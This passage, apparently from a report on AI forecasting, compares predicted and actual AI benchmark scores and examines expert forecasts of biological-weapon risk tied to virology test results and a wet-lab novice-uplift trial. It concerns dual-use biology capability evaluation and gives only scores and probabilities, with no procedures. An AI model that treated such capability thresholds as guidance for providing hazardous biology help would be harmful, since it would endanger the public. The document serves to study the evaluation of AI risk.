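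The objection doesn't apply to the finding about the order in which AI accomplished the tasks. If the 2022 researchers had underestimated AI equally on every task, they would still have predicted the right order, but Alexander calculated a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they predicted and the actual order. They expected AI to master *Angry Birds* first, but by 2023 it still hadn't, though it could write essays and explain its moves in games. This evidence is weak, because AI had accomplished fewer than a third of the tasks and many of the predicted years were only a year or two apart. But it suggests that the researchers were wrong about which things are hard for AI as well as about how fast AI was improving. The error about speed may be easier to correct, since by 2025, after several years of public surprises, the median forecasts in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed were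 mostly close to the results.

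## Predictions made since late 2024: coding, cybersecurity, computer use and research mathematics

By the end of 2024, AI had been beating forecasts on written tests for three years, and forecasters could take that into account. From November 30th, 2024 to January 20th, 2025, Binksmith and colleagues ran a survey through AI Digest, a website that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI. Respondents predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. The table compares their median forecasts with the results, using Epoch AI's figures.

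| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

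On RE-Bench, a score of 0 means the model did not improve on the code it was given, and 1 means it matched a human expert's solution.

These forecasts were far more accurate than the 2021 forecasts for MATH. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the medians missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 40. On OSWorld, the respondents' forecast of 60% was also closer to the result than an extrapolation of the trend. The record had risen from about 12% in April 2024 to 24.5% at the end of the year, and extending that trend for another year gives about 43% with a straight line or about 54% with a line in log-odds. The medians were still too low by about 7 points on average, mostly because of Cybench.

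The respondents were not typical experts. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter. About three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of researchers, the forecast for a similar milestone was 2042.

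The results within the group count against the explanation that a group of optimists happened to be asked about a fast year. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did, but were slightly less accurate, by a margin that chance could easily explain. High forecasts also brought mixed results for staff of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped to run the survey. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast. But Jonas Vollmer, who came 10th of 413, lost the most ground on SWE-bench Verified because his forecast was too high, and two colleagues made the same mistake on RE-Bench.

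### Wrong starting points

Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts and found two likely causes of the error. Some respondents cited the difficulty of the tasks and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies not to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but the companies did publish them.

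The incorrect starting score was a third cause. The forecast rise from 35% to 62% is a gain of 1.11 in log-odds, and the same gain from the true record of 45% leads to about 71%. If the respondents were predicting a gain from the starting score, the error in that score explains nearly half of the 20-point miss.

Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high for a similar reason. Some respondents took OpenAI's 71.7% for o3 as the record, although the survey's rules excluded it. Binksmith and colleagues report that the best score under the rules was 62% that December. Other respondents started from 55%, which would have lowered their forecasts. The optimists also argued that the new reasoning models suited these problems, that companies trained specifically to do well on the benchmark, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were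 broadly right, and finds it slightly puzzling that the record didn't end the year nearer 90%.

The survey's worst financial forecast also started from an outdated figure. The organisers put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the latest month's revenue times twelve) at $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024, excluding the much smaller xAI, was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Here the outdated figure explains only a small part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

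### The FrontierMath forecast

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but it combined two groups whose medians missed in opposite directions. OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey, and the reported record jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after. If more of them had answered early, the overall median would have been too low. Although the median was accurate, only 76.5% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the FrontierMath result.

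Like the contestants who forecast MATH in 2021, the early group wrongly assumed that a score near zero would rise slowly. The later group gave too much weight to a single jump, as Epoch AI's reviewer admits he did too. In May 2025 he expected the record to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and he considered even 75% a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve the undergraduate problems and most of the graduate ones would score close to 75%. He now thinks these levels, which describe difficulty for people, don't separate the problems AI can solve from those it can't.

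### OpenAI's risk levels

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would go from "low" to "medium" and a 65% chance that model autonomy would do the same. Both had happened by May 2025. The median forecast for "high" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk was 30%, and Epoch AI counts that as a yes too. The fourth question, about persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. The average Brier score on the other three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to each.

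Three questions are too few to show much, but the reasons behind the 30% are informative. A model could reach "high" either by giving meaningful help to people with basic training or by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat. Many respondents argued that truly new threats would be hard for AI, and Epoch AI's reviewer thinks they were right. They also doubted that AI would help beginners much. He thinks they were wrong about that, because GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in late 2025, seems to have met that condition. He links this to a study from earlier in 2025 in which superforecasters and biologists badly underestimated such help.

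OpenAI had warned in its report on Deep Research, a tool for long research tasks, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a passage Binksmith and colleagues quote. Most or all of the respondents had answered before the report came out.

The respondents therefore predicted test scores fairly well and the danger judgement poorly, and a safety panel has to make both kinds of prediction.

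### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, launched a standing panel in June 2025. Every month it surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers, so haste is unlikely to have caused their errors.

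In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

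A reader of the institute's post cautioned in a comment that the 33% was 5 problems out of 15. When the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved only one of the 15, and together they had solved three. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. However, the record is the best result of many models, which makes a lucky score more likely. The forecast was clearly too low, but it is hard to say by how much, because each problem is worth almost 7 points.

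METR, a research organisation, tests AI models to measure their *time horizons*. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes successfully 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the panel's spring 2026 survey opened on April 20th. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected a record of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On May 8th, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

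The experts could have anticipated faster progress from the trend at the time. Their forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies doubling about every seven months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters had just cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5, partly because new models kept following the faster trend seen since 2024. Doubling every 4.5 months would give about 5.5 hours by the end of the year. The median expert also gave AI a 50% chance of reaching an 8-hour horizon by 2030. Together, the two forecasts imply that the horizon would double only about every two and a half to three years after 2026. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but it had not begun when they made their forecasts.

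These two misses may not be typical of the panel's forecasts, because early results are again a skewed sample. A forecast of the year's highest score can be shown to be too low as early as January, but it can't be shown to be too high until the end of December. Nobody seems to have scored all of the panel's resolved questions yet, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for the 2022 tournament, so the panel's overall accuracy is unknown.

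### What mathematicians and question writers expected

Experts who write or review a benchmark know its questions well, so their expectations are a useful comparison. Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, is a large set of expert-written questions, kept only if leading models had failed them. The best models at first scored below 10%. Humanity's Last Exam called it plausible that AI would pass 50% by the end of the year. The best models without tools finished 2025 well short of that, while some with web search and code execution came close or just reached it. The forecast was slightly optimistic or about right, depending on whether tools count.

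Three Fields Medallists and an Olympiad coach who reviewed FrontierMath in 2024 all called its problems exceptionally hard. One of the medallists, Terence Tao, thought that in the near term, without a real expert in the area, nearly the only way to solve them was to pair someone like a graduate student with AI and algebra software. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 24% on the benchmark. Tao gave no date or score, so his remark can't be checked as a forecast. But Binksmith and colleagues showed it to everyone who took their survey, and it may have lowered some of the early answers.

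The mathematicians were probably right about how hard the problems are to solve properly, but the benchmark scores only the final answer. FrontierMath's designers meant each problem to have less than a 1% chance of being guessed correctly without the mathematical work. Epoch AI's reviewer says that models can still sometimes reach the answer with an informal argument that no mathematician would accept as a solution. Experts estimating a model's chance of answering a particular question could easily underestimate it if they judge whether the model can work through the full solution, because the model may have an easier way to the answer.

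The same risk exists in computer use. Respondents who gave low forecasts for OSWorld tended to argue that the tasks required understanding what was on the screen, which language models did badly. But Epoch AI points out that AI can do much of the benchmark without using the graphical interface.

### Flawed questions

A forecast can also look wrong, or right, because of faults in the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified marks a solution by running software tests on it, and some of those tests reject correct solutions. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark, estimated that 5 to 10% of its problems were faulty, and doubted that these explained why the record score stopped near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

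If no model could pass any of those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The record of 80.9% would then be close to the maximum, and the respondents' forecast of 88% would have been impossible. But Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, and these must include some of the faulty ones. OpenAI's audit suggests an explanation, since it also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the official fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes. Because faulty tests lowered scores and memorization raised them, nobody can say exactly what the best model would have scored on a sound version with problems it hadn't seen. The 7-point overshoot is well within this uncertainty.

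FrontierMath has a similar problem. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A wrong answer in the key is among the most serious errors, because correct solutions are then marked wrong. If one answer in ten had been wrong, a model that scored 40.7% would have scored about 45% on a corrected test. The forecast of 40% would still look good, but it would have missed by about five points instead of less than one.

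OSWorld changed while people were forecasting scores on it. A major update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, and about a tenth of them depend on live websites, according to a colleague quoted in Epoch AI's review. After the review came out, the final score changed from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error.

Faulty questions on a safety test could lead evaluators to treat a dangerous model as safe. Suppose that a panel sets a cut score of 30 correct answers out of 50, assuming that the answer key is right, but five answers in the key are wrong. A model exactly as capable as the panel's borderline model would get only about 27 marks, so the evaluators would treat it as safe.

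### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on January 25th. It asks about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people with their work. The questions run until December 31st, so nobody can score the full set yet, but several forecasts can already be compared with events.

One of the survey's questions concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into a single number. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, had a market on the same question, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* In March 2026, its odds implied a median of about 172. Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, predicted 169 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The index stood at 154 in January and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast nearly matched that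 trend. In September, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, slightly above the trend.

Forecasts of METR's time horizons have been less accurate. Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon (the same measure, with success half the time) at the end of the year was 24 hours, compared with a record of 4 hours and 49 minutes in January. By early March she thought 24 hours was clearly too low. The odds on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a doubling time of just under four months, compared with about five in her forecast. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated Mythos's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Cotra had allowed for this by setting her 80th percentile at a horizon too long for METR to measure, so it may never be possible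 to score part of her forecast properly.

In January, Cotra also made ten yes/no predictions about what AI would manage by the end of the year. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she checked them in mid-August with help from two AI models. AI had done or probably done three of the easier five: beating a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and making a simple story game from a one-paragraph request. A coherent four-minute video seemed close, and it was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder five, AI had arguably managed only one, which was to write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. It had proved new results, but people doubted that it could explain them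 well enough to write the paper.

She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of completed tasks doesn't show that yet. Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December 31st, and as of August it had completed three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones. Her evidence is that AI had completed so many with more than four months left. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

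Mathematics was furthest ahead of her predictions, and it has advanced further since. Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier to FrontierMath in the summer of 2025. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model scored about 5% on it at launch, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September 2026. An index of 37 benchmarks can stay close to its trend even when scores in one subject rise this much.

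### When extending the trend works

Some forecasts since late 2024 have been too high. The most detailed of these is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario described. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote the scenario, later raised the figure to about 75%. In spring 2026 they shortened their estimate of METR's doubling time because AI had improved at coding faster since the end of 2025 than they expected.

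Most other forecasters underestimated progress throughout this period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, which were too slow. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This ranking agrees with the 2022 tournament's results on AI. Both may reflect optimism more than knowledge, in which case the ranking would reverse in a slow year.

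One-year forecasts have been most accurate when forecasters had a correct, recent starting score, the record was already rising, and many companies were competing to raise it. RE-Bench and the Epoch Capabilities Index met these conditions, and forecasters could have predicted them well by extending the trend, with little insight into AI. Forecasts have failed when the score was still near zero, as on FrontierMath before o3 and on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, because a few early results of 2% or 7% give almost no indication of how fast scores will rise. They have also failed when the published starting score was out of date, and when experts saw the trend but assumed, without evidence, that it was about to slow.

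A panel that sets a cut score usually has no trend to extend, because its questions have no history of scores. Much of the improvement in forecasts since 2021 came from watching record scores rise, so it may not carry over. The panel must also guess how a model that is good at one kind of task will do on another, and people who follow AI closely still get this badly wrong. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that he had expected the 50% time horizon on software tasks with easily checked results to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. He now thinks it is about 20 times as long, and that more than 100 times is plausible.

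## Predictions about biology and virology tests

In the winter of 2024–25, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists and superforecasters to predict AI results on a virology test with no published scores. They estimated when AI would match a team of top virologists on the test, and how much more likely a deadly epidemic would become if it did. Few studies come so close to a safety panel's job, because the same people judged both a test score and the danger it implied. The median respondent expected AI to match the team after 2030, but it had done so by April 2025.

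### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a person or a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Virologists learn much of this skill at the bench or from colleagues, and little of it appears in textbooks. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio discarded any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. The questions cover standard methods that people could use for good or harm, and leave out a small amount of material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

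In the multiple-choice format, each question lists four to ten statements, and the test taker gets credit only for selecting all the correct ones and no others. Random guessing succeeds between one time in 15 and one time in 1,023, depending on the number of statements, so even a low score shows some knowledge. This scoring rule also magnifies differences between test takers. If a question has six statements and each judgement is independent, someone who judges 78% of statements correctly will get the question right about 22% of the time, and someone who judges 87% correctly will get it right about 43% of the time.

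The real scores were close to these. SecureBio gave virologists questions from the fields they knew best, and they averaged 22.1%. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. The first model to beat the median virologist, Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out in February 2024, ten months before the Forecasting Research Institute's survey began.

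*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any source except AI models and colleagues. In a real laboratory they would have asked colleagues, so 22.1% is the score of specialists working alone and fairly quickly.

SecureBio has since revised the test, and models have moved further ahead. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models on the revised version's 107 text-only questions. It also gives results on three other SecureBio tests.

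| Test | Questions | Expert mark | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (revised, text only) | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% |

The expert marks are approximate, because SecureBio gave experts different subsets of questions on some of the tests. All 13 models beat the expert mark on the pathogen and molecular biology tests.

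### What the forecasters predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Of the experts, 59% worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only. Most of the experts had doctorates, and the group included the heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks.

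Respondents first estimated the chance that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. They then re-estimated it for thirteen scenarios, in each of which AI had gained a particular capability by early 2026. They also predicted when AI would gain each capability. In the virology scenario, AI had to beat the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's test.

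The median respondent expected the virology result after 2030. A minority expected it by then, but most forecasts were wrong. Most experts thought the capabilities in the survey would arrive between 2030 and 2040. The superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts. In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts had been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI.

At the time of the survey, nobody knew how a team would score. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the researchers tested teams afterwards because respondents had attached so much risk to this scenario. Working with SecureBio, they found that o3 already matched the best team. Strictly, this may not count, because the survey had asked when AI would outperform the team, but that makes little difference when the forecasts were more than five years out.

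The Forecasting Research Institute thinks that AI has probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written answers to questions about biological threats. Results on long-form tests can be hard to interpret because they depend heavily on which materials the test takers have. On a different long-form virology test, Zhang and colleagues gave novices the main scientific paper on the subject. Novices with AI scored 53%, and those without it scored 58%. The researchers suspect that AI added little because novices could read the answers in the paper instead of having to search for them.

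Other scenarios concerned what people could do with AI's help. In one, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus in a laboratory, and in another, a tenth of them. Test scores can't establish whether either has happened.

### The score as a danger threshold

The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team's test score. Superforecasters gave similar answers. The team's score is in effect a danger threshold, though not one set by law or company policy, because the estimated risk was five times higher if AI reached it. It resembles a cut score set by a panel using the Angoff method, except that it came from the results of real people who took the test.

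The risk estimates also show roughly how unlikely the experts thought an early result was. The 0.3% baseline covered every possible future, including those in which AI matched the team by early 2026. If the risk in those futures was 1.5%, their probability could be at most 20%, because a higher probability would push the baseline above 0.3% even with no risk in the other futures. (Medians don't have to obey this rule exactly, since they may come from different people.) The experts' two sets of answers are therefore consistent with each other, and both were wrong about the date.

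The 1.5% may reflect the danger from stronger models that forecasters expected by 2028, rather than from a model that just matches the team. The question described a result in early 2026 and asked about the risk in 2028. Someone who had expected AI to match the team in the 2030s would have taken the early result as a sign that progress was much faster than they had thought, and would have expected even stronger models by 2028. They could reasonably quintuple their estimate of the risk for that reason, even if a model that only matched the team would add little danger by itself. The estimate could therefore mislead a safety panel, which needs to know the danger of one particular model.

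The experts' answers to another question suggest that they also gave the score a lot of weight. Their median estimate of the risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus was 1.25%, slightly less than for the test result. The gap is small enough to be noise. But one would expect the score to raise the risk by less, because it is only indirect evidence that AI could help amateurs, whereas in the influenza scenario AI had already helped them.

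Safeguards greatly reduced the estimates. In the influenza scenario, the median expert's estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. One version of the safeguards also required the most advanced models to be proprietary. The models in Reflection AI's comparison are open-weight, and the best of them scored well above the virologists, so in that respect conditions are now further from the safer scenario.

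Nobody can check these probabilities in any ordinary way. The chance of a century without such an epidemic would be 22% if the true risk were 1.5% a year, and 74% if it were 0.3%. Even a hundred years without one would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about three to one.

### Did the threshold change anyone's mind?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a second study after August 2025, when SecureBio's results had been public for some months. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely the same kind of epidemic was in 2028, using a slightly broader definition that also counted epidemics causing $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was again 0.3%.

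If the first group had correctly predicted their reaction, an estimate closer to 1.5% would have made sense, because the condition had been met. The second group consisted mostly or entirely of different people, and some of them may not have known about the test results. They may also have expected better safeguards. But I think the simplest explanation is that people find a threshold more alarming when they imagine it than after a model has crossed it and they can see that the world looks much the same.

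The respondents also disagreed widely with one another. In the second study, the median risk estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a separate analysis, estimates that the annual chance of an attack by one person would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI made many more science graduates capable of producing a dangerous pathogen and planning an attack. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed it reached similar medians, again with high uncertainty. The increase is about as steep as in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, but it is conditional on a change in what people can do, which is much harder to measure than a test score.

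People who have seen the scores still disagree about how high a score should cause concern. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets its threshold for concern at the average expert's score on several biology tests. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) objects that some companies set their thresholds so high that a virologist, who could certainly do serious harm, would fall below them. This is a good argument if a given score means the same thing for a person and for a model. It may not, because a virologist who scores 22% also has years of hands-on experience.

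Reflection AI assessed its model Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as limited, although Beam scored 52% on the revised virology test, about two and a half times the expert score. By the standard of the 2025 survey, a model like Beam would be well past the threshold.

### Why the forecasts were late

Forecasts of other benchmarks went wrong when the starting score was out of date, and these respondents had no starting score for either side of the comparison. According to TIME magazine, they did not know that SecureBio was already testing AI models on the same skill. SecureBio published the results only in April 2025, after the survey had closed.

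A respondent therefore had to guess how good the virologists were as well as how good AI was. Individual specialists got fewer than a quarter of the questions right, which was worse than even SecureBio had expected. The best team did no better than o3, which got more than half of the questions wrong, although most people would expect a team of top virologists to do very well.

Overestimating the virologists could by itself account for much of the error. Suppose a respondent expected the best team to score 80%. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result and o3's, about six months apart, the leading score rose by 0.43 in log-odds. At that pace AI would reach 80% in early 2027. Progress looks slower from o3 to the best open-weight model in Reflection AI's comparison, and at that pace AI would reach 80% in about 2030. The second estimate is probably too late, since open-weight models tend to trail the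 best proprietary ones and the test has changed. Still, a respondent who greatly overestimated the virologists could have predicted a date around 2030 even with a fairly accurate view of AI.

If the respondents mainly underestimated AI, their error would carry over to a panel that judges only a model's chance of answering each question correctly, but it would not if they mainly overestimated people. The study doesn't show which error was larger, because respondents predicted when AI would match people, not what either would score.

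There is some evidence that biologists also knew little about current models. After building the test, SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part whether an AI that matched their performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all said they were not using AI in their work. These virologists were not the survey's respondents, though they came from a similar profession. People who had never asked a model for help with an experiment would have had little reason to think it could help.

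Public results from other tests could have corrected that impression. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored about 87% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, compared with 60% for human experts. Respondents could reasonably have dismissed this result as textbook knowledge, since SecureBio designed its own test to measure what textbooks don't teach. Unfamiliarity with AI can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters, who habitually look up recent evidence, also predicted dates that were too late.

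Respondents may also have taken "matching a team of virologists" to describe practical skill. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure that deliberately asks experts for this kind of inference. They consider a model that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, and infer what else it could probably do. A respondent who reasoned this way would have imagined an AI that could stand in for a team of virologists in general, and would have expected it much later than an AI that could pass their test. This reading would also explain why the test result raised the estimated risk as much as the influenza scenario did.

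The virology score does predict one kind of help, which is with answering written questions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten people without a science background scored 27.7% on virology questions when they had AI and 5.1% when they had only the internet. Experts scored 22.2%, but they had less time than the novices. When other novices did real laboratory work in 2025, AI helped them much less than forecasters had expected. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), writing for SecureBio in *2025 in Review*, say that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question".

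### How much one early result proves

One possible objection is that the forecasters made thirteen predictions and people remember the one that failed. If the forecasters had given each capability a 10% chance of arriving by spring 2025, and the capabilities were independent, two or more would arrive by then about 38% of the time. The two early results would then be unremarkable. If they had given each one only a 2% chance, two or more would arrive less than 3% of the time, and the results would be strong evidence of bias. A median date after 2030 is compatible with either probability.

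The two capabilities aren't independent, either. A model that does well on virology troubleshooting will probably also write good long answers about biology, so the second result adds little evidence beyond the first. As with other date forecasts, the first errors to show up are predicted dates that were too late.

Forecasts on other biology tests would settle the matter better, but few people seem to have recorded any. Some tests have scores but no predictions to compare them with. On BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, human experts average about 38%. AI Frontiers reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's o4-mini had reached 34%. By July, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gave the same model 45.1%. The 11-point difference, probably due to how each group ran the test, is large enough to determine whether the model crosses a threshold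 set at the expert average. On ProtocolQA, which also tests protocol troubleshooting, the best model in each report scored within about two points of the experts' 79%.

The limited other evidence mostly points in the same direction. Most respondents to the AI Digest survey thought OpenAI was unlikely to declare "high" risk in this area by the end of 2025. SecureBio, which knew the virology questions better than anyone, was surprised to find that models had already overtaken virologists a year earlier. Parry and colleagues note that benchmark results have generally exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations. These surprises overlap, so together they are weaker evidence than independent ones would be.

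The Forecasting Research Institute told TIME that it planned to survey the original respondents again, to see whether their estimates of the risk had risen as they had said they would. If they still put the risk at 0.3% rather than near 1.5%, they were wrong about how the score would change their estimates. For setting a threshold, this is the most important part of the study to test, because a panel asked to describe a borderline dangerous model in advance could make the same mistake.

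## Predictions about how much AI helps people do real work

Forecasters expected AI to take years to match top virologists on a written test, but it took only months. However, they greatly overestimated how much the same generation of models would help beginners in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, measured that help in the summer of 2025, and Parry and colleagues collected forecasts before anyone knew the results.

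### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site gave 76 of them the internet alone and 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand, but nobody was taught laboratory technique. The staff who judged their work did not know who had used AI.

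The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks, which together are a proxy for reconstructing a virus. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed them.

So few people finished that this comparison gives little information about small effects. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. On a typical task, people with AI succeeded about 1.4 times as often, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success or more than doubled it. The model estimated a roughly 85% chance that AI helped at all. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps and succeeded at the easiest core task about six days sooner.

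### What forecasters expected

Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each trial group would complete the core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts and the figures the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
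| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median biosecurity expert was between the other two groups. For the AI group, the overall median had a signed error of about +22 points, while most errors on tests were negative.

Luck could explain part of the gap between the forecasts and the results for the internet-only group, but not the gap for the AI group. If 12% of beginners could really succeed with the internet alone, five or fewer out of 76 would do so about 9% of the time. With AI, a true success rate of 27% would practically never produce four or fewer successes out of 77, and even the superforecasters' 16% would do so only about 0.4% of the time. The forecasters' idea that AI would roughly double the success rate is harder to reject. For the core tasks, Hong and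 colleagues' model gives a ratio of 1.32 with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, which includes a doubling.

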